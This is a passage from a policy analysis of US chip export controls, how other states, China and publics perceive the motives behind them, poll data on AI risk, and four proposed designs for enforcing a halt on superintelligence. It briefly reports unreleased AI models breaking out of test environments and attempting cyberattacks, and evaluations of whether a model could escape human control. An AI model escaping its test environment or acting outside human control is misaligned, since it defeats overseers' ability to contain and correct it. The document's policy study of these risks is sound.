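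Their officials had also been helping with enforcement. Singapore investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations. Indonesian officials searched the premises of Megaspeed's subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks with no processors in them. Malaysia had required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025. Companies appear to have moved the goods that got through because it was profitable, which fits Early's finding that sanctions-busting is mostly commercial. Embargoed goods can therefore pass through a state even when its government is cooperating with the embargo.

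The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, moved closer to Washington in return for chips. It had been on the American list of countries with restricted access, but in July 2026 the United States let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists military cooperation against Iran, more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States and the country's own export controls among the reasons. Two Emirati AI companies received approval that expires in April 2027 unless they become American companies by then. A third state would learn from this that aligning with the United States can bring access to chips, but it would not find a safety standard that it could meet while remaining neutral.

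Other governments invested in their own computing power. In February 2025, four weeks after the diffusion rule, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. Each would have around 100,000 chips, twice the rule's basic allowance for a country such as Poland. The EU had wanted more computing power for years, though the timing of the fund suggests a reaction to the rule. India had approved its national AI programme ten months before the rule existed. Both were hedging against the US government, but they planned to rely heavily on American chips, which it could withhold.

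White House adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that controls would tighten again if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Chinese analysts in the same article expected tighter controls to limit China's access to computing power but speed its shift to domestic chips. If that shift succeeds, the United States will have less to withhold in any later dispute over an AI agreement.

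### Whether motive is needed to explain the reactions

Self-interest explains much of this without reference to motive. The European governments that complained loudest in January 2025 faced limits on their own chip purchases, while the ten EU members in the top group lost nothing directly. India and Israel complained for the same reason. Yet the European Commission spoke for the whole union, including the favoured ten, which suggests that Europeans were bothered by the unequal treatment as well as the loss of chips.

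Dependence on the United States explains the Dutch and Japanese restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China better than concern about sales does. China accounted for about a quarter of ASML's revenue in 2023, yet the Dutch government restricted the trade. Both countries rely on American protection, and the United States could have applied its own export controls to their machines because they contain American parts. Southeast Asian governments likewise need American chips for the data centres they hope to attract. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) reports that experts there saw a risk to the region's reputation as well as to those ambitions. Governments this dependent on the United States would probably cooperate whatever they thought of its motive.

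Chinese pressure might explain why so many of them avoided naming China or defending the American case, which dependence on the United States does not explain. In May 2025, after Washington warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could break American law, Beijing said that anyone who helped to enforce the warning might be breaking Chinese law. That autumn the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. A small state that saw this has good reason to call its own controls "country-neutral". But Thailand was willing to name China, which shows that the pressure is not overwhelming, at least when the subject is smuggling.

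These three forces are large enough to leave little of third states' behavior for perceived motive to explain. The record is closer to a pattern in which states follow their trade and security ties whatever the terms, which would count against the report's main expectation. But it is only a partial test, because the terms never came close to mutual restraint. Nobody knows whether Singapore or the Commission would have done more to support an embargo that also limited American laboratories.

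China's treatment of the H20 is better evidence that motive can matter. By August 2025 Chinese companies could buy the chip again and wanted it, yet regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws and then discouraged purchases. The Financial Times reported that senior officials had turned against the chip partly because they found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting. Beijing also wanted customers for its own chipmakers and may have feared hidden controls in American hardware, so the insult was probably not decisive. Still, officials who had complained for three years about being denied chips turned some away after Lutnick publicly explained the purpose of the sale.

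## Statements and polls: which fear governments and publics hold

The United States did not give loss of control over AI as a reason for any of its chip controls, so four years of reactions to them can't show how other states would treat an enforcer that gave that reason. It is also unclear whether any major government fears loss of control strongly enough to act on it. In the autumn of 2026, leaders in Washington and Beijing voiced both fear of a rival's dominance and fear of shared catastrophe, while many other governments talked mostly about getting access to the technology.

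### American officials on winning and on runaway AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. President Trump replied the next day that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", and that critics were bringing up "things that won't happen" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He then wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and argued that China would gain most from a slowdown (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, 2026). It was the third day in a row he had pushed back against calls for safety rules (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026).

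"Whoever wins AI wins" is close to a pure statement of the dominance belief. In the race model described earlier, it amounts to setting W at 1, so the loser gets nothing. The fear is older than these remarks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a decisive Chinese advantage in AI would end American economic and military dominance, and some people think it could also end Western liberal democracy. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense signed a memorandum that mentions "the AI arms race" in a passage about system architecture. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, notes that the memo assumes there is a race without arguing that there is one. That makes it better evidence of what officials believe than a campaign speech, although the Pentagon published it knowing that outsiders would read it.

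Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the danger differently, naming weaponization and runaway AI as two risks the leaders should discuss. This account is second-hand, from *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a Townhall article by Mark Beall, a former director of AI strategy at the Pentagon. The catastrophe belief centres on runaway AI. Weaponization means people using AI to attack, and Beall's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find unpatched flaws in every major operating system. A criminal with such a model would threaten both countries, so Washington and Beijing could cooperate against weaponization even if neither believed that AI might escape control.

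Some politicians voice both fears at once. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", and also wanted the United States to keep its edge over China, because losing it would be a national security threat. Beall combines the two aims in a policy he calls a "competition floor". Below the floor, the two governments would coordinate on weaponization and runaway AI. Above it, the United States would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls. An American official could sincerely hold this position, but China would probably judge the offer of safety cooperation by the tighter export controls that came with it.

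Trump's public position then changed within two months. On 24 September, the day he met Xi Jinping at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). During the visit, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). By 26 September, the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). American and Chinese officials had been discussing guardrails privately while Trump rejected them in public, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

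The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", but gave no details (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). He still wanted to stay ahead. He may have changed his mind about guardrails, or he may have hidden his interest in them before the negotiation and wanted something to announce afterwards.

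Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, calls the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the rule would work. The rule extends Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. Rules of this kind limit how armies use AI, so a secret training run would not break them.

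The word "superintelligence" has also become a poor guide to what American officials believe. After the September summit, the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An American official who mentions superintelligence may therefore mean only the AI already on sale.

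### Chinese officials on control and on being held back

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 expressed both concerns. It asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and it opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The official record of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should guard against its safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Since that wording dates from 2023, it is weak evidence that Chinese leaders have become more worried. The record doesn't mention joint guardrails or military decisions.

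Translation can also obscure which fear a statement expresses. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Xinhua's English version has "safety risks" where the version that Thorbecke quotes has "security risks". To an English reader, safety suggests accidents and security suggests enemies, so the translator's choice can make the same sentence sound like fear of the technology or fear of a rival.

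The strongest Chinese statement was an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The essay warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims conflict with what people expect of it, and that such AI might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom jacquesthibs cites, thinks no outlet with that much authority had used stronger language about existential risk. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", which need not imply a system that keeps improving itself, but the warning about human survival does not depend on that phrase.

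Jacquesthibs gives two better reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, and the essay does not call for slowing down. A change of policy would be easier to recognise if China gave something up, for example by limiting what its own laboratories may train.

Other Chinese officials rank the dangers differently. In September the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks that put threats to social stability first, mainly deepfakes and influence operations, and cyberattacks second. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that the essay did not mention extinction. That same month China dismissed warnings from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering". According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Beijing sees the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold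 China back. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up. If many people in China share this view, American warnings meant to slow the AI race could instead encourage it.

Actions are better evidence than speeches, and some of China's suggest real concern. Between January and June 2025 China issued as many national AI safety standards as in the previous three years, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay that cites the research group Concordia AI. In September 2026 Beijing added loss of control to its AI Safety Governance Framework. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of severe risks, and DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4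 Pro could escape human control. This behaviour is recent, and of the 857 Chinese models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a published safety report from the developer.

Thorbecke also suggests that Chinese leaders have a selfish reason to fear runaway AI, because it could threaten the party's grip on power. This makes their fear easier to believe, since they could want AI under control without caring about humanity as a whole.

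China might still reject American enforcement. The party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists whom Beall met in China complained about export controls, limits on remote computing and trade blacklists before they asked to shift the conversation from competition to managed risk. When he mentioned that Washington and Moscow had slowly learned to cooperate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of them replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Beall's hosts may have been bargaining, and he was there as an advocate of American pressure. But their complaints resemble the reaction to Europe's carbon charge, when governments accepted the danger of climate change but still distrusted the state that imposed the charge.

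### Third states and the fear of exclusion

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. The declaration raised the possibility of catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI.

Since then developing countries have talked more about access to AI. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that governance was also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". That April about fifty African states backed a declaration in Kigali that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. In July the BRICS leaders called for UN-centred AI governance that would address the needs of developing countries as well as the risks. China has responded to this demand, and Roytburg describes it as courting the rest of the world with open-source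 AI.

A government that expects to own no frontier laboratory may care little which superpower wins and may think extinction a remote risk, yet still worry that a treaty would lock it into buying AI from the countries that wrote the rules. A limit on very large training runs would restrict almost nothing such a state does today. Whichever fear an enforcement coalition's founders expressed, the state might join in return for access to approved systems, or refuse if the coalition resembled the American diffusion rule.

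The states most willing to sign safety commitments can enforce little by themselves. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

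Al Jazeera reported that António Guterres, who called two weeks later for a global framework within a year, also wanted independent oversight. A UN secretary-general has no AI lead to protect, so other states have less reason to suspect his motive than an American president's, but he also has no chips to withhold. The United States had already rejected such a body in September 2025, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government opposed any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

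### What people say when pollsters ask

Pollsters have asked about AI danger in different ways. In 2023 Reuters/Ipsos and YouGov asked Americans how worried they were. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, asked in 2025 whether anyone should build it. Gallup and the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Americans to weigh safety against speed. YouGov, polling for the campaign group ControlAI, asked the British public about a possible ban, and Ipsos compared attitudes across 32 countries.

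| Poll | Sample and date | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 4,415 US adults, May 2023 | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% agreed, 22% disagreed |
| YouGov | US, 2023 | Concern that AI will cause human extinction | 43% at least somewhat concerned |
| AI Policy Institute | About 1,000 Americans, mid-2024 | Use the US lead to stop any country building powerful AI, or build it fast to outpace China | 50% chose stopping, 23% building |
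| Ipsos | 32 countries, spring 2024 | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 83% agreed in China, 39% in the US |
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 UK adults, January 2025 | Ban on developing smarter-than-human AI | 60% in favour |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, spring 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until proven safe and controllable, or never |

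Roussel and colleagues cite the Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroborating the Future of Life Institute's result. The percentages are similar, but respondents were answering different questions. Somebody who thinks AI poses risks to humanity may want to prohibit it, regulate it or have their own country build it first. The institute's 64% also includes both people who want to wait for proof of safety and people who never want superhuman AI. An enforcer that certified its own laboratory as safe could satisfy the first group but not the second.

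A more recent AP-NORC poll, from October 2026, found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast, but the finding doesn't show why. Many Americans object to AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as its use of farmland, water and electricity. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% opposed a new data centre in their own community. A government could not count on these people to support an embargo on a foreign laboratory.

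Americans mostly choose safety when a question forces a choice between speed and safety, but most also want to stay ahead of rivals. In the same Gallup survey that found 80% support for safety rules, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 59% want both safety rules and a US lead, as Speaker Johnson does.

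The AI Policy Institute's question comes closest to asking about enforcement, since the more popular answer, chosen by 50%, had the United States preventing "any country" from building a powerful system. The wording did not make clear whether "any country" included the United States. Some respondents who chose it may have wanted mutual restraint, and others may have wanted the United States to use its advantage to keep everyone else out. The result therefore cannot show that half of voters hold the catastrophe belief.

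There is less evidence from outside the United States. The British result suggests that support for a ban is not limited to Americans, though ControlAI chose the question. The Ipsos figures suggest far more optimism about AI in China, but the statement was about products and services, which people can welcome while fearing a superintelligence. Online samples in China also tend to be more urban and better educated than the population, and respondents may be reluctant to criticise something the government promotes. Polls that ask Chinese respondents to choose between falling behind and losing control are hard to find. This gap is serious because the Chinese public would judge any embargo on a Chinese laboratory.

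People in other countries tend to doubt both superpowers. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Trust to regulate AI at home differs from trust to punish another state over it, but an enforcer that begins with little trust will have to do more to convince people of its motive.

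### Whether more worry would bring restraint

Roussel and colleagues see the polls as part of a wider trend. They cite the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, and a statement two months later in which hundreds of researchers and the heads of three leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also cite the safety institutes that governments then founded. They think the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which brings a stable moratorium closer.

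Part of that trend has since reversed. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and his administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new government can abolish institutions that its predecessor built to address a danger.

The inference also overlooks that, in their own model, a state's choice depends on its fear of catastrophe relative to its fear of losing. Suppose one of two equally matched states puts the winner's advantage, W, at 0.7 and the cost of catastrophe, C, at 1. It will pause if its rival pauses, because C is above the threshold of about 0.8. If AI then advances, and W rises to 1 and C to 1.5, the threshold rises to about 1.6 and the state races, even though it fears catastrophe more than before. Spectacular progress in AI could easily raise both W and C, and a poll that measures only worry about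 extinction would miss the rise in W.

Almost nobody has measured whether the public is willing to punish other countries over AI. A person can favour a ban on superintelligence without accepting lost exports, more expensive electronics or the risk of retaliation to impose it on another country. Governments have not been specific about punishment either. Neither the American nor the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting describes a penalty for a state that lets its AI out of human control.

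## Proposed AI agreements: how their enforcement plans treat the two fears

Researchers and campaigners wrote the detailed plans for punishing a breach. Four of these plans differ considerably in who would enforce the agreement and what the enforcer would give up.

### Four designs

The earlier example of a secret training run is based on a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts all progress towards superintelligence, including their own, possibly for decades. The preamble cites the prospect of "the deaths of all people" as the reason and does not mention anyone's lead in AI.

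*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a 2025 paper by Amadori and others from the group behind the taxonomy of doctrines, proposes an agreement that would begin without the superpowers. Its first members would be middle powers, which are countries with some economic weight but no realistic chance of winning an AI race. The agreement would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, and it would penalise any state that pursued superintelligence, including the United States and China. The proposal appeals to both fears, because a middle power could be destroyed if a superpower lost control of its AI and subjugated if the superpower kept control.

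In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the threat of sabotage, rather than a treaty, to restrain the superpowers. They expect a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance to sabotage the project, covertly at first and by open force if that fails. They think this threat already deters such bids, and they call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

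In October 2026, Simon Goldstein and Salib proposed that the United States threaten to throttle trade with China to get a deal in which both countries slow AI development. They expect China to reject permanent second place. They wrote after several unreleased AI models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, so their concern is partly about control of AI.

| | US–China halt | Middle-power agreement | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Trade threat |
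|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | The two superpowers, then other members | A coalition that can start without them | Any rival that feels threatened | The United States |
| Who is bound | Members by treaty, others by pressure | Members by treaty, others by pressure | No superpower, formally | Both countries, once they agree |
| What triggers penalties | Forbidden training or research, or hidden chips | Pursuit of superintelligence | A bid for dominance | China's refusal to slow down |
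| How penalties escalate | Sanctions, then force | Export controls, sanctions, then economic isolation | Covert sabotage, then open force | Heavier trade restrictions |
| What ends them | Proof that the activity has stopped | An end to the project | An end to the bid | A mutual slowdown |

The entries for what would end the middle powers' penalties, the sabotage and the trade restrictions are inferences from what triggers them.

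The halt and the middle-power agreement mostly fit the catastrophe column of the table near the start. The trade threat is mixed, because a single great power would coerce its main rival, as the dominance belief suggests, but the deal it wanted would slow both of them.

### How the halt would handle a breach

Under the halt, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not satisfy the accuser, the complaint could go to an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council could order more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware.

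Scher and colleagues would treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. This would make it harder for an enforcer to excuse a friend's training run as harmless, or to condemn a rival's because of who the rival is.

However, the council could order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either superpower could veto one on its own territory. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto. Scher and colleagues partly get around it by letting any member with credible evidence take Protective Actions on its own, normally after milder measures have failed. The council would review the action afterwards. A Chinese veto could therefore keep out the coalition's inspectors but would not rule out an American attack, and vice versa. In the worst dispute the agreement could face, each superpower would act on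 its own intelligence, and third states might have no neutral finding to rely on.

China would have an equal say in running the agreement, but states that joined later would have much less. They could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. American and Chinese auditors might work inside their laboratories. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council is faster and reflects where power lies, and they expect it to expand. India could still repeat much of its complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although this time the founders would accept the same limits on training as everyone else.

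The precedents cited for Protective Actions may also worry third states. They include the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that states use force to stop weapons programmes, but Iran and Iraq were both adversaries of the United States, and Russia and China condemned the 1998 and 2025 bombings.

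### Whether rivals can unite as they do in wartime

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025) defends the halt by comparing it to wartime alliances between enemies. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. The essay argues that if superintelligence is at least as dangerous as the Nazis were, the United States and China must not let their rivalry prevent a halt.

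The essay concedes that the AI threat may not look clear, external or defeatable. The lack of an external enemy seems the most serious of these problems. Athens and its allies faced an outside enemy in Persia, but each leading member of an AI coalition could itself build what the coalition exists to prevent. Members would therefore have to watch each other at least as closely as they watched outsiders. Even a shared enemy did not stop the Allies in the Second World War from preparing for later rivalry. The United States and Britain hid the atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union, whose spies found out about it anyway.

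The essay's examples are also all alliances that formed, and in most of them the enemy had already attacked, so nobody had to be persuaded that the threat existed. The essay expresses hope that the danger of superintelligence will become clear in time. It describes a plausible future in which one superpower is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, the other has only enough doubt to hesitate, and some other states and companies are openly hostile to the halt. Members of such a coalition would have very different motives, and the states they coerced might attribute the least flattering one to all of them.

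### What the middle powers could enforce

The middle powers roughly fit the role of neutral punisher supported by the laboratory experiments. The 20% threshold also deals with the fear of acting alone, because a state that signs early does not have to penalise anyone until enough others have signed.

The threshold measures a coalition's economic weight but not its control of the chip supply. The European Union and India would narrowly meet it, with the EU providing most of the economic output and India most of the population. They would control ASML's machines, but not the factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that make most of the chips and memory. They would also penalise their largest customers, since the United States and China together buy more than a quarter of the EU's goods exports.

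A middle power could instead ally itself with one superpower and hope that the superpower respects its independence after winning. The proposal calls this the Vassal's Wager. Reactions to American chip controls suggest that many governments would take the wager, at least while they depend on American chips and protection. Appealing to both fears is useful here because a government that thinks extinction far-fetched may still doubt that a superpower with overwhelming AI would honour its alliances.

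### Threats that the target believes

A government that fears a rival's dominance would itself benefit from stopping that rival, so the rival has good reason to believe its threats. This may be the best argument for basing enforcement on the fear of dominance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, includes a scenario in which such a threat restrains even the leading country. An American company develops AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States owns about 80% of the world's AI chips. China, fearing American superintelligence, threatens war. The two governments then agree to a mostly one-way arrangement in which China checks that American development is moving slowly and perhaps receives older models or a share of the economic gains.

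But a threat also needs an assurance, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The target must believe that the pain will stop if it complies. It will give up its project only if

L × (d − c) > V,

where L is what the penalty costs the target, d is the chance of suffering it after defiance, c is the chance of suffering it after compliance, and V is the value of the project.

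Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty would inflict a loss of 100 on the target and the project is worth 40 to it. An enforcer that fears the target's rise is 90% likely to impose the penalty if the target defies the agreement, and 60% likely to impose it even if the target complies. Complying reduces the target's expected loss by 30, which is less than the project is worth, so the target continues. An enforcer that fears the project itself is 60% likely to punish defiance, because it has less to gain privately, and 10% likely to punish after compliance. Complying now reduces the expected loss by 50, so the target stops. The dominance motive makes the threat of punishment more credible, but it also makes the assurance that compliance will be spared less credible, and either effect could be larger in a particular case.

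Goldstein and Salib provide some of this assurance by asking for a mutual deal. They also do not need China to share their fear, which is an advantage over the halt. But the United States bought only about 11% of China's exports in 2025, according to Chinese customs figures, and exports are about a fifth of China's economy. Losing the whole American market would therefore cost China sales worth roughly 2% of its output, and less once its exporters found other customers. In Drezner's data, targets often held out against coalitions that did more damage. China could also retaliate with its controls on rare earths, as it did in 2025.

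China Focus doubts that economic pressure would work at all, because a decade of tariffs and export controls failed to discipline even American companies operating in China. This is weak evidence about how the Chinese government would respond, since a state protecting its security weighs losses differently from a firm protecting its profits. If anything, a state that regards AI as vital to its survival would accept a bigger loss than a firm would.

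A trade threat could also discredit the safety argument. In September 2026 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, therefore wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest and says that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cautions that China may feel compelled to race if the story of an AI race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. A public threat to China's trade would make that story more convincing.

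However, separate talks might never produce a slowdown, because if China sees little danger and expects to catch up, it has no reason to slow down without pressure or payment. Goldstein and Salib's plan would be easier to defend if Washington first slowed its own laboratories, but Washington would then have given up something it could have traded.

### When the target calls the halt a trick

Chinese commentators made this accusation within days of Dario Amodei and other AI executives appealing for a slowdown in September 2026. Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) describes the appeals as a Hongmen banquet, a Chinese byword for an invitation that conceals a trap. China would be asked to join the slowdown and accused of shirking responsibility if it refused. If it joined, rules on testing models and monitoring computing power might follow American industry standards and limit its ability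 to catch up. Huxiu's essay interprets Amodei's logic as being that the United States can go a little slower as long as China does not narrow the gap.

Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that Americans who wanted to slow AI down and Americans who refused to were both trying to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Nothing American officials say can refute this accusation, and a speech about extinction won't persuade people who see both positions as containment.

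Third states may be easier to persuade, and they can check the accusation against the terms. The halt would address Huxiu's complaint about who writes the rules, because China would have to agree to them, but it would not fully address the complaint about catching up. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, states could keep using the AI they already had, but no state would get access to another's models without the owner's permission. The country with the best models and the most chips at the start would probably still have them decades later. An enforcer who sincerely feared catastrophe could therefore still be proposing terms that kept its rival permanently behind.

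Americans have the opposite suspicion, that China would use a pause to overtake them in secret. Monitoring in Gan's model is meant to deter this. Gan also shows that a leader that slows down alone loses its lead if its rival's own research advances faster, unless the leader finishes first. A unilateral slowdown is therefore dangerous for a government that fears domination, and that danger would make the slowdown hard to dismiss as a trick.

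### States that doubt the danger

A state that does not believe in the danger will see an embargo as coercion, however fair its terms. Scher and colleagues admit that neither superpower was worried enough in 2025 to accept their proposed halt. Their plan relies on leaders coming to understand the risk, and the coalition would have to coerce other leaders who remained unconvinced.

An agreement could require less of states by making the limits conditional. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, in which neither side has to trust the other. Such a pact should appeal to states that doubt the danger, because they expect the warning never to come. Suppose a state would lose 20 units of benefit by stopping. If it puts the chance of a warning at 5%, its expected loss from signing is only 1 unit. A state that puts the chance at 60% has an expected loss of 12 units,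 but it also expects far more protection. If the warning did come, the doubtful state would already have agreed on what counted as evidence, so it would find it harder to call the penalty arbitrary.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for warnings, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear and because, once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as its training. If they are right, a conditional pact would be easier to sign but more likely to fail. The escapes from test environments that Goldstein and Salib mention could have served as an early warning, but no government had yet agreed to treat them as one.

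### What extreme fear would permit

The catastrophe belief has its own legitimacy problem, because almost any measure looks mild beside extinction. Scher and colleagues require Protective Actions to be necessary and proportionate, but the proportionality test does little to restrain a government that believes a foreign project might kill everyone. If the government put the chance at 10%, it would weigh its attack against an expected 820 million deaths. Even at a chance of one in ten thousand, the figure would be 820,000.

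The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a warning. In 2002 American officials argued that waiting for proof of a nuclear programme might mean waiting for a mushroom cloud. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The United States and Britain invaded two weeks later without the Council's approval. France and Germany, both American allies, opposed the war. Many officials may have been sincerely afraid, but that did not make the war legitimate to governments that trusted the inspectors.

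The draft contains several safeguards against this. A state that took Protective Actions would have to state its purpose publicly, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It could not use the action to annex territory or change a regime, and the council could penalise it for misuse. These limits go further than anything in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where each state judges for itself when a rival has gone too far. But the draft lets a state skip the milder steps in an emergency, and a government frightened enough to attack will probably believe it faces one.

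Fear of a rival's dominance can justify action as drastic as fear of shared catastrophe can, because a government that expects permanent subjugation also has little to lose. The severity of a penalty therefore shows how afraid the enforcer is, but very little about which fear it has.

### Features that could make the motive believable

An enforcer that fears catastrophe has to do things that an enforcer seeking dominance would avoid. The four proposals include at least five such measures, and related cases provide some evidence about each.

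| Feature | Proposals that include it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | Halt, middle-power agreement, trade threat | The largest CFC producers cut their own output under the ozone treaty; India and China reject Europe's carbon charge although European firms bear a similar cost |
| Independent finding of a breach | Halt, in part | A rule that allowed fines only for selfish choices removed the effect of paying the punisher |
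| Penalties that bind allies | Halt, middle-power agreement | Hungarians and Poles reacted no better to accusations from a report on all EU members |
| Shared benefits | Halt, for permitted uses | China and India joined the ozone treaty after its members agreed to fund compliance |
| Stated exit | Halt | Iraq in the 1990s, where the enforcer disowned the exit |

Nobody has tested any of these features under an AI agreement, and only the experiments separated a feature from most of what usually accompanies it.

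*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws on international relations research for ways the US government could show that it would not use powerful AI to trample on others. It answers the objection that companies, not the government, are building the technology by pointing out that the government already buys AI from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI under contracts capped at $200 million, and may become more closely involved with them. This is a good reason to begin with the government, but a promise about military use would not reassure a state that fears an accident. That state would want limits on training, which would have to bind the companies.

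Such measures rest on the theory that restraint is informative when it requires a sacrifice a hostile state would be unwilling to make. The political scientist Andrew Kydd applies this theory to the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and in December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops. Kydd argues that concessions like these helped convince Western governments that Soviet aims had changed. But the Soviet economy was in trouble, and the cuts also saved money. The United States has no comparable need to slow its AI laboratories, so an American slowdown would be a clearer signal.

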